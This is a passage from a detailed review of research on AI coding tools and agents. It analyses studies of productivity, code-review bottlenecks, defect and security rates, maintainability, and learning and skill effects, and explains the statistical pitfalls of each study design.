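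The choice of average also affects the estimate, as it did in METR's late-2025 trial. Demirer and colleagues average developers' percentage gains, so someone who makes one commit a week counts as much as someone who makes a hundred, and the less active developers gained most. The Microsoft estimate uses average output, which gives more weight to busy engineers.

The 24% is also close to the 26% that Cui and colleagues found in the randomized trials of an early version of Copilot, but the tools and comparisons differ so much that this agreement does little to confirm either number.

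Some of the extra pull requests at Microsoft were probably new tasks. In a survey of people who had attended an internal event about agents, one respondent said that Copilot CLI had let them make changes they would never have taken on before, such as splitting up a huge test project. The researchers did not measure the quality or value of the additional code.

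## From more code to shipped software: two large telemetry studies

Microsoft's 24% figure measures merged pull requests, which a team still has to test alongside other changes and release before people can use the software. Each pull request may also be a small part of a feature that takes months. Two studies from 2026 followed the work through these later steps, and both found that AI raised the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software.

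### Code and finished work at 718 firms

The first study, the August version of Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), uses data from Jellyfish, whose analytics platform lets companies monitor their engineering teams. It covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include coding activity on GitHub, calendar meetings and progress on *issues* in Jira, where teams list bugs to fix and features to build. An issue counts as resolved once its code is in live use. An *epic* is a whole project or feature.

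The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton used *staggered difference-in-differences*, comparing each adopter with firms that adopted later or never did. They counted the work of everyone at an adopting firm, including people who never used the tool.

After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Coding assistants had smaller effects of 12%, 9% and 5%, of which only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. Resolved issues and epics rose slightly after firms adopted either kind of tool, but these increases were not statistically significant. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%.

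Productivity could have risen even though the number of issues stayed flat, if each issue had become larger. Chen and Stratton therefore trained a machine-learning model to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. Productivity could also have risen if firms had produced the same output with fewer staff. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers.

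These results assume parallel trends between firms that adopted early and those that adopted late or never. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because buying software involves security checks, legal approval and pilots, and the time these take varies between firms for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. But a fast-growing firm may also get through these steps faster. That would exaggerate the effects on both code and resolved issues, so it cannot easily explain why code rose while resolved issues barely did.

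The adoption date is also imprecise. In a related analysis for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first business license for Copilot or Cursor, so earlier use through personal accounts would make the measured effect smaller.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms, and the new estimates are larger. The software writer Chris Woodruff summarizes them in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

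| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant, at most +12% | +14%, borderline significant |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the August version's upper limit, so that limit no longer holds. Agents may have improved over the extra five months, the sample of firms changed, and some work may have needed more time to finish. An issue doesn't count as resolved until the code is live, so a study that ends soon after adoption counts the extra code but misses some of the issues that code later resolves. Even in the new version, resolved issues rose less than half as much as pull requests.

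### Slower reviews

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes the August figures from Ars Technica's coverage. The time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and the number of comments per pull request rose by 35%. The share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%.

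The higher volume of pull requests could by itself explain the longer wait. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to completed review is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). Suppose a reviewer can handle 20 pull requests a day and receives 12, so that this time averages an eighth of a day. If arrivals rise by 23%, to 14.8, the average rises by 53%, even though the code is no worse and each review takes as long as before.

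The increase in requested changes is harder to explain this way. The code may have been worse when it reached reviewers, or reviewers may have become stricter. In the November estimates, according to Woodruff, pull requests waited 60% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself then took 59% longer.

The rise in comments is weaker evidence because AI was writing 23.3% of all review comments at these firms by March 2026. If the 35% rise includes those comments and AI wrote few before the rise, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 ≈ 1.04).

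Labor also shifted from writing code to reviewing it. The November version estimates that coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%. If firms produced 36% more pull requests with 23% less coding labor, each hour of coding yielded about 76% more pull requests. A study that timed only coding would therefore report a much larger gain than one that counted resolved issues at the same firms.

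### From lines of code to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured output at six stages, from lines of code to *releases*, packaged versions of a program that others can install. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a pull request.

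Their *matched event study* divides each person's weekly output by that person's average before adoption, then compares each adopter with a match from a year earlier. If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9 (+125%) and the match goes from 4 to 5 (+25%), the estimated effect is 100%. The main results use weeks 21 to 30 after adoption to leave out the initial burst of experimentation. In the first week, users of interactive agents made 259% more commits.

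Matching adopters to developers from the previous year keeps undetected AI users out of the comparison group, but anything else that changed on GitHub between the two years could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Adopters and their matches showed similar trends in the 11 weeks before adoption, which makes a large bias of this kind less likely.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
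|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

The column for autonomous agents covers only the agents' own work, as a percentage of what the developer produced before. These percentages would overstate the agents' contribution if developers delegated work they would otherwise have done themselves. Pull requests are an exception to the general decline in that column, probably because these agents open pull requests themselves.

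The paper's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, come from adding the columns. The autocomplete estimates are for developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, and the agent estimates are for developers who adopted agents in 2025, so no group was observed making the whole gain.

The rows also cover different people. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the estimate for releases excludes everyone who had published none in the weeks before adoption. For Claude Code, this reduces the sample from 17,346 adopters to 2,800. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, compared with 62% among the most active quarter. If people who publish releases are more active than average, part of the fall from 109% to 20% comes from the change of sample. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since Demirer and colleagues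 found a similar decline at different levels of activity.

The gain in releases also varied by tool. It was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code, but close to zero for those who adopted Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. The study's design can't show whether the tools or their users caused the difference.

### How far extra code can replace later work

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, such as reviewing and coordinating. If output at one stage grows by a factor G and the effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

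G′ = [θ·G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The parameter θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the previous stage's output rises by 1%. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of the earlier output can replace effort at the next stage. At σ = 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. A high σ means plentiful code could make up for scarce review.

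They chose the values that best fit the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for later work. Starting from the 228% gain in lines, these values give gains of 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36% measured), 19% for pull requests (11% measured), 13% for projects (14% measured) and 9% for releases (10% measured).

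An elasticity this low caps the benefit of faster coding. As G grows without limit, G′ approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so even unlimited code would raise the number of files by only 59%. At the last stage, it would raise releases by 9.4%, barely more than the 9.1% that the formula gives for autocomplete.

Agents exceeded these ceilings, with interactive agents raising files by 187% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help directly with later stages. If so, the gap between code and releases should narrow as agents take on more of the process.

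The value of 0.25 is uncertain because Demirer and colleagues fitted two parameters to five numbers and assumed that both stay the same at every stage. They describe the exercise as suggestive. In the model, the whole decline also comes from a shortage of later effort. If part of the decline has another cause, extra code may be a better substitute for later work than 0.25 implies.

### Other reasons for the decline

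AI may write longer code for the same feature. If a feature that used to take 100 lines now takes 150, lines rise by 50% and nothing else changes. Demirer and colleagues accept that this could inflate lines and files for agents, but argue that it doesn't apply to autocomplete, because developers accept or reject each suggestion. That argument isn't conclusive, since a developer may accept a suggestion longer than what they would have typed. The largest drop in the autocomplete results is from lines to files, and longer code would affect the estimate of σ most at that step.

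Longer code cannot explain why pull requests rose more than resolved issues at the Jellyfish firms. Researchers could test directly whether AI makes code longer by having developers build the same features, to the same standard, with and without AI, and comparing the length of the code. METR's early-2025 trial found inconclusive evidence that it does.

Developers may also divide the same work into smaller pieces. If a developer who used to submit one pull request for each issue now submits two, pull requests double but resolved issues don't change. Demirer and colleagues argue that smaller commits and pull requests would make the decline look too small, because they inflate the counts at later stages. This is true of the drop from lines to commits, but smaller commits would exaggerate the drop from commits to releases.

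They also found that the number of lines per commit did not fall. This is reassuring only if developers using AI don't need more lines of code to do the same work. Experienced engineers could check this by estimating how long a sample of pull requests would take by hand, without knowing which ones involved AI.

Some of the extra code may be for work that matters less, including the Cadillac tasks that people take up only because AI has made them quick. A developer might try out an idea that is never released, or fix a small problem that nobody had listed as an issue. Chen and Stratton's check on issue size does not address this, because two issues can take equally long and differ greatly in value.

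App stores provide some evidence about value. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to discover and try new ones. App stores also exclude the internal software that many developers work on. Inside a company, managers could rank tasks by value before they know which ones developers will delegate to AI.

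Limited review capacity has the most direct support, from the longer waits at the Jellyfish firms. Data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated checks on code, also suggest that unfinished work is building up. Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026) reports that checks on changes still in development rose by 40% between the first quarter of 2026 and August, while most teams delivered software no faster.

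But slow reviews don't prove that faster ones would produce much more useful software, since reviewers may be holding back code that isn't worth releasing. An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen teams more time for review. If review is the constraint, those teams should finish more issues without a fall in quality or value. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton project that software output will rise by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341% if it speeds up as much as coding.

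Firms may also tighten their review rules. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that their employer began to require senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. The resulting delay is part of the effect of adopting AI, but better management could reduce it even if the tools stayed the same. If a firm tightened its rules for unrelated reasons when it adopted agents, the study's estimate of the agents' effect would wrongly include the delay.

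### When one developer's code takes another's time

Code review also creates a problem for studies that compare developers within a company. Suppose a team has ten developers who each merge 10 pull requests a month. Five of them start using an agent and go up to 14. The other five spend more time reviewing the additional code and fall to 8. The team now merges 5 × 14 + 5 × 8 = 110 pull requests instead of 100, a gain of 10%.

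A difference-in-differences study of the same ten people would find that users gained 4 and non-users lost 2, and estimate an effect of 6 pull requests, or 60%. It would count the harm to non-users as a benefit to users. Economists call such effects on other people *spillovers*. Let a be the change in each user's output, s the change in each non-user's output and p the share of developers who use the agent. Then:

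- estimate from comparing individuals = a − s
- average gain per developer in the firm = p·a + (1 − p)·s

When s is negative, the comparison overstates both the effect on users and the gain to the firm. Neither formula shows what would happen if everyone adopted the agent, because a and s would change once no non-users were left to do the extra reviews. Spillovers can also be positive, for example if one person's agent writes tests that help the whole team. The comparison then understates the effect on users.

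This bias could affect Microsoft's 24% figure, because the researchers predicted adopters' output from that of non-users at the same company. The evidence on its size is mixed. At Microsoft, an engineer's use of Copilot predicted slightly more pull requests from teammates, not fewer. But in the company's randomized trial, senior developers' estimated output fell, possibly because they had to do more reviewing.

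Randomizing individuals does not solve the problem, but comparing whole teams captures most of the spillovers when reviews stay within a team. Reviews often seem to stay among people who know the code. In Chen and Stratton's November data, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews.

Chen and Stratton compared whole firms, so their result includes the burden on colleagues. This may be one reason they found a 23% rise in pull requests, while Demirer and colleagues found a 65% rise for interactive agents. But the firm-wide figure also includes people who don't use agents, so the difference doesn't measure spillovers. If developers responsible for a third of a firm's pull requests each produced 65% more, the firm's total would rise by about 22% without any spillovers.

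## Defects and maintainability: when assisted code is not comparable code

The rise in requested changes that Chen and Stratton found could mean that AI wrote worse code, or only that it wrote code for different tasks. Delegated tasks differ from others in both how long they take and how likely they are to go wrong, so comparisons of defects have the same selection problem as comparisons of time.

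### How AI can add bugs while delegated code has fewer

Suppose a team does 100 tasks by hand and delegates another 100 to AI. In this example, AI causes 50% more bugs on both routine and complex tasks, but developers mostly delegate the routine ones.

| Kind of task | Bugs per 100 tasks by hand | Bugs per 100 tasks with AI | Tasks done by hand | Tasks delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 10 | 15 | 20 | 80 |
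| Complex | 40 | 60 | 80 | 20 |

The tasks done by hand produce 34 bugs (2 + 32), and the delegated tasks produce 24 (12 + 12). The delegated code has 29% fewer bugs, even though AI increased bugs in every kind of task. If developers had done the delegated tasks by hand, those tasks would have produced only 16 bugs (8 + 8). The observed difference of −10 bugs is the sum of +8 from using AI and −18 from selection bias.

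The bias can also make assisted code look worse. Many of Anthropic's staff delegate debugging, for example, and code that has already caused trouble may well need fixing again. Bugs also differ in severity. If developers keep critical work for themselves, the average bug in delegated code does less harm, which a simple bug count doesn't measure.

Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted (undid) Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. When a person fixed a bug, the previous commit to the same file also came from an AI less often than chance would predict. They treat this as evidence against the idea that AI systematically introduces more defects. But agents may have worked on safer files, which could explain both results. The second measure also counts only fixes made by people, while Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that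 70% of the confirmed fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent.

### Bugs per line, per pull request and per unit of value

AI increases lines of code far more than it increases finished software, so the choice of denominator can determine whether the defect rate appears to rise or fall. Here is a hypothetical team's output in a month without AI and a month with it.

| | Without AI | With AI |
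|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Pull requests | 10 | 20 |
| Value of the work | 10 | 12 |
| Bugs | 10 | 15 |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 10 | 5 |
| Bugs per pull request | 1 | 0.75 |
| Bugs per unit of value | 1 | 1.25 |

The assisted code has half as many bugs per line and somewhat fewer per pull request, but users get 25% more bugs for the same amount of useful software.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) counted later commits to the main file in each merged pull request over 90 days. The median was 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Almost all of Claude Code's apparent tenfold advantage comes from the size of its pull requests, which changed a median of 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 2.5 later commits per pull request for Claude Code and 2.8 for people.

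The number of known bugs also depends on how hard people look for them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, but in Kraishan's data, pull requests from Copilot's agent averaged 3.6 human reviews. Close review removes bugs before the code is merged, so the tool looks better in any study of merged code, which also leaves out the time reviewers spent. Light review leaves more bugs in the merged code. Agents may also make small bugs so easy to fix that developers fix ones they used to ignore, which would raise the number of fixes even if the number of bugs did not rise.

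### "Echoes of AI": can another developer extend the code?

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for someone else to work on later. The experiment avoided task selection by setting the tasks for its 151 participants, 95% of whom were professional developers. It ran between October 2024 and January 2025.

In the first phase, participants extended the search function of a small Java web application. Borg and colleagues did not randomize AI use in this phase. People who habitually used AI and preferred working with it could use it, and the others worked without it. There were 39 working solutions with AI and 37 without. The median time was 30.7% shorter with AI, and after adjusting for Java skill and experience with AI, the estimated saving was 55.9% for the most habitual users. The AI group had more Java beginners, which would normally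 slow it down, but people who like AI may differ from the others in ways the adjustment doesn't cover.

In the second phase, 75 new participants each received a randomly assigned solution by an unknown developer from the first phase and had to extend the search function again, without AI. Forty participants got a solution written with AI, and 35 got one written without it.

| Outcome of the second phase | Starting from code written with AI | Starting from code written without AI |
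|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. CodeHealth is an automatic score that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to maintain. CodeScene, the lead researcher's employer, produces the score.

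The trial makes a very large loss of maintainability unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75. The interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes (about a fifth) slower. Nearly half of all participants also took breaks, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with participants' own estimates.

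The randomization made the developers who extended the code comparable, but not those who wrote it. Developers who like AI wrote all the AI-assisted solutions, so any difference could come from them rather than the tool. After adjusting for the first developer's skill and experience, Borg and colleagues estimate that AI use by a habitual user raised the later CodeHealth score by 0.10 points (95% credible interval 0.02 to 0.19), which is too small to matter much.

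Of the people who started from AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complicated method more complicated, compared with 31% of the others. But 20% of those who started from AI-assisted code also removed this kind of complexity problem altogether, compared with 9% of the others.

CodeHealth is an average across files, so a solution does not score lower for being long. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a library, for a feature to which no one in the other group devoted more than 660 lines. That solution had the second-highest CodeHealth score in the first phase. Someone still has to maintain the extra lines, and a single extension task lasting a few hours would reveal little of that work.

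### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed whole projects for months. They found 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025, and treated the file's date as the adoption date. Using staggered difference-in-differences, they compared these with 1,380 projects that never added one but had the same main programming language and similar activity over the previous six months. Developers in either group may have used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the study estimates what Cursor added to the tools people already had.

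Commits rose by 55% in the first month after adoption and 15% in the second, but He and colleagues found no significant gain after that. The decline in code quality lasted longer than the gain in speed. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30%, and *cognitive complexity*, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%. Duplicated code did not change significantly.

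This pattern could arise without any fault in the AI's code. Warnings and complexity accumulate in a codebase, while commits are counted afresh each month. Suppose a project has 10,000 lines and normally adds 200 a month, but adds 3,000 in one busy month. Its output then returns to normal, but the codebase stays almost 30% larger than it would have been, and probably has more warnings and complexity. If developers tend to set up Cursor just before a burst of work, the study would find a brief rise in speed and a lasting rise in warnings and complexity even if Cursor had no effect.

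The main estimates partly adjust for the size of the code. He and colleagues fitted a second model of how size, speed and quality affect each other from month to month. In that model, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. The 9% estimate is better evidence than the 42% estimate that code written with Cursor is more complex than code people would have written themselves, although projects that adopt Cursor may also take on more complicated features.

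He and colleagues argue that the added complexity later slows projects down. But by their estimates, complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the speed gain from Cursor, so this can't be the main reason the gain faded. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. The gain did persist in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files, but those may just have been busy months.

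*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used a similar design for agents, dating adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. Both studies have the same timing problem, so their agreement does not remove it. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that quality fell most in projects that gave their agents the least structured instructions. Better instructions may help, or careful teams may be more likely to write them.

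### Agent code and human code in the same project

Comparing code within a project removes differences between projects, such as their standards and how often they change. Xia and Miller (2026) did this for 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026 in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* They tracked each new line until another commit changed or deleted it, and classified the purpose of that commit. They also adjusted for file type, because test code differs from code in the main program.

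Within projects, later commits changed agents' lines of code at an 11% higher rate than human lines, a difference that could easily be chance. But the rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, was 49% higher (95% interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human ones. In the raw data, more of the agents' lines survived to the end of the study (76%, compared with 66% of human lines), but that comparison is misleading, partly because agents' lines were newer on average.

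Takerngsaksiri and colleagues reached a similar result by counting pull requests. They looked for pull requests that fixed a problem in an earlier one, and had people and a language model check each candidate. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (1.10 to 2.39). The pull requests date from the first half of 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

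Neither study could compare tasks of equal difficulty. If developers gave agents the easier tasks in each project, agents' true effect on bugs is worse than these figures suggest. The true effect is better than they suggest if agents mostly built new features, which tend to need more fixes than small edits do. Undetected AI use in the "human" code would usually shrink the measured difference between agent and human code.

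Measurement choices also affect the results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analyzed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. In 15 of 22 analyses that compared code from Devin, an autonomous agent, with human code across projects, developers changed Devin's lines sooner. These analyses treated every line as independent, but one commit often changes many lines of a project at once. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference. Comparisons within projects showed none. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. This could reflect higher quality, but developers also leave unimportant code alone.

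Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, and the result on corrective changes depended on how they classified commits. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgments (0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while language models agreed much better (about 0.7). Xia and Miller used keyword rules and gave unclear cases to a language model. One of the two researchers checked 100 commits by hand and found agreement of 0.94, so their labels may be more accurate than those from keywords alone. The 49% figure still needs confirmation with other classifiers.

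Kraishan's results look more favorable to some agents. Developers reverted 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of human ones and 14.5% of Devin's. However, the Codex figure covers 17,756 pull requests, and only 9,750 pull requests across all agents came from projects that also had human ones in the data, so most of the comparison is between different projects. Kraishan also notes that people may give agents bounded, well-specified tasks, and that his design cannot separate the effect of task choice from that of code quality.

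### Security flaws

Early security research tested what the models could produce. Kraishan recounts that an experiment by Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in roughly 40% of Copilot's completions in situations chosen for their security risk. The experiment doesn't show whether Copilot made software less secure, because it didn't measure how often people introduce vulnerabilities in the same situations. Two later experiments, one by Perry and colleagues and one by Sandoval and colleagues, studied programmers working with AI and reached partly conflicting conclusions. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) observes that benchmark studies of security still typically lack a matched human baseline.

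Xia and Miller scanned the files in each commit before and after the change and counted the new warnings. Per line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as people in the same projects, and 1.51 times as many severe ones (1.33 to 1.70). Agents also added outside software with known vulnerabilities at 1.10 times the human rate. The warnings are automatic, and some are false alarms. Because the rates are per line, the difference per feature is larger if agents write more lines for the same feature.

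Review may reduce the problem. When the share of a project's pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, later commits changed agents' lines about 6% more often relative to human lines. The figure counts all changes, not just security fixes, and projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways.

Kraishan found the opposite for security, with a suspicious pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Much of the difference came from passwords and keys written directly into the code, which appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. Agents may be more careful with passwords, or people may keep tasks that involve passwords for themselves. His search for text patterns is also cruder than Xia and Miller's scans and can't confirm that any match is a real vulnerability.

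### Code that passes the tests but is not finished

Many studies and benchmarks treat code as finished when it passes automated tests. This also makes comparison difficult, because a human developer's merged code has usually met more requirements.

In August 2025, METR published an evaluation using 18 tasks from two of the projects in its early-2025 trial. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes. All four that passed the developers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

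METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average, so about a third of the work remained. Across all 15, the average repair would take 42 minutes, or a little over half the original time. A developer would also have to write the instructions and find the faults. These are rough estimates by people who did not maintain the projects.

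A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers of three open-source projects judged 296 pull requests by AI agents. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that grades solutions with automated tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

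Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had once merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests, compared with 35 points before it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

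Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, and such tests can reject other valid solutions. To check for this, METR showed maintainers 31 failed solutions to 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid solution for only one issue, so this error is probably much smaller than the opposite one in METR's data.

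Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review, so the 24-point gap does not measure what agents can do with help. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the agents.

Like the benchmarks, studies of uplift can leave out work that a reviewer would require. The early fixed-task experiments relied on automatic tests, so their time savings may not account for this work. METR's early-2025 trial included it.

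## Learning effects: practice with the tools and loss of skill

A developer who starts using an agent in January works differently by June. They have probably learned to give clearer instructions and to choose more suitable tasks to delegate. They may also have become slower at coding without AI because they practice it less. The agent has probably changed too, because AI companies release new models every few months. Each of these changes affects the measured benefit of AI, and most studies measure only their combined effect.

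### Four things that change over time

The same change in developers' skill can bias three study designs in different ways. A short trial gives AI to randomly chosen people for a few hours or days. A before-and-after study compares developers' work since adopting AI with their earlier work. In a switching trial, such as METR's, each person does some tasks with AI and others without it.

| What changes | Short trial | Before-and-after comparison | Switching trial |
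|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with the tool grows | Understates the gain for practiced users | Result depends on how long after adoption the study measures | Averages early and late attempts |
| Judgment about delegation improves | Understates the later benefit of free choice | Combines better choices with a new mix of tasks | Averages early and late choices |
| Skill without the tool weakens | Misses the loss, unless participants already relied on AI | Misses the loss, unless it also affects work with AI | Lengthens the no-AI tasks, so AI looks better |
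| The tool improves | Result soon becomes outdated | Mixes the improvement with the effect of practice | Averages several versions of the tool |

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand. With AI, it takes 110 minutes in the developer's first month and 80 in the sixth. A short trial in the first month would measure a 10% slowdown, and a before-and-after comparison in the sixth would measure a 20% saving. Neither shows how much of the 30-minute improvement came from practice and how much from a better model. The before-and-after comparison would also count anything else the developer learned in those months as an effect of AI.

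Switching trials also have a problem with *carry-over*, where working in one condition affects later work in the other. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a randomized reading experiment with 168 participants. Everyone did the final problems without AI. Participants who had used it earlier solved 76% of these problems, while the others solved 89%. The earlier AI users also skipped more problems.

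If something similar happens in coding, it makes AI look better than it is. Suppose AI makes no difference to a 100-minute task, but tasks done by hand take 10% longer when they follow an AI-assisted one. If half of the tasks done by hand follow an AI-assisted one, the average without AI is 105 minutes, and AI appears to save about 5%. The same carry-over in METR's first trial would mean the true slowdown was about 25% (1.19 × 1.05 = 1.25), not 19%. Carry-over can also work the other way, for example if a developer learns about part of the codebase from AI and then does the next task by hand faster.

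Some evidence suggests that people get better results from AI with practice. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get a successful response. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the difference in success rates was about 5 percentage points, which fell to 3 after accounting for the type of task and was 4 with all of Anthropic's statistical controls. The choice of task therefore seems to explain only part of the difference.

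But this comparison does not follow the same people over time. People who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, which would leave the more successful users in the long-standing group. Claude itself judged success from the transcripts, and the data cover many kinds of request besides coding. A higher success rate also doesn't measure how much time AI saved.

### The dispute over experience with Cursor

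Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear argued that METR's first trial mostly measured people learning an unfamiliar tool. He pointed out that only one of the 16 developers had more than about a week's experience with Cursor. METR replied that most of the developers had plenty of practice with language models. The disagreement is about whether skill with a chatbot carries over to an editor with a built-in agent.

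Becker and colleagues examined how the effect of AI varied with hours of Cursor use, counting both use before the trial and time spent on AI-allowed tasks during it. The slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours. Only one developer had more than 50 hours, and that developer's tasks took roughly 25% less time with AI.

After the paper appeared, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. Including their tasks changes the estimate for more than 50 hours of Cursor experience from a time saving of about 25% to roughly zero.

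Both figures are too imprecise to mean much, because each developer contributed so few tasks. The trial's standard error is about 0.08 in log time. For one developer with a sixteenth of the tasks, it would be about four times as large, or 0.32. A measured saving of 25% would then have an interval from a 60% saving to a 40% slowdown. With two such developers and an estimate of zero, the interval would still run from a saving of about 36% to a slowdown of about 56%.

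A larger trial could measure the difference between experienced and inexperienced users more precisely. It would need roughly ten developers in each group, each doing about 15 tasks, to have a good chance of detecting the difference between a 20% time saving and a 19% slowdown. It would need more developers if the effect of AI varies a lot from person to person.

Even then, the difference might not be due to practice. Developers decide how much to use Cursor, and those who find it helpful have more reason to keep using it. Becker and colleagues also raise the possibility that long use of AI makes developers worse at working without it. A heavy user might then show a large time saving because they had become slower at tasks without AI.

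The flat pattern over the first 50 hours is evidence against quick learning, but slower learning remains possible. Participants had only about 20 hours with AI allowed during the trial. One of them, who had little earlier experience with agents, thought that Cursor's agent was easy to learn and that the size of the codebase mattered more. But this developer had decided that writing custom rules and tools for the agent wasn't worthwhile for just nine AI-allowed tasks. Someone who used an agent every day might decide differently. The 18% saving among returning developers in METR's second trial doesn't establish whether slower learning occurs, because the tools had changed as well.

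### Learning a new library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Anthropic that tested whether using AI on an unfamiliar task reduces what developers learn from it. All 52 participants used Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistance. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, although 29 of them reported at least seven years of coding experience.

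None of the participants had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to write two small programs with it, one that printed a timer while other functions ran and one that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

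The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average (23 minutes versus 25), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). All 26 people with AI finished the second program, but four of the 26 without it ran out of time. If the average counts those four at the 35-minute limit, it understates the time AI saved.

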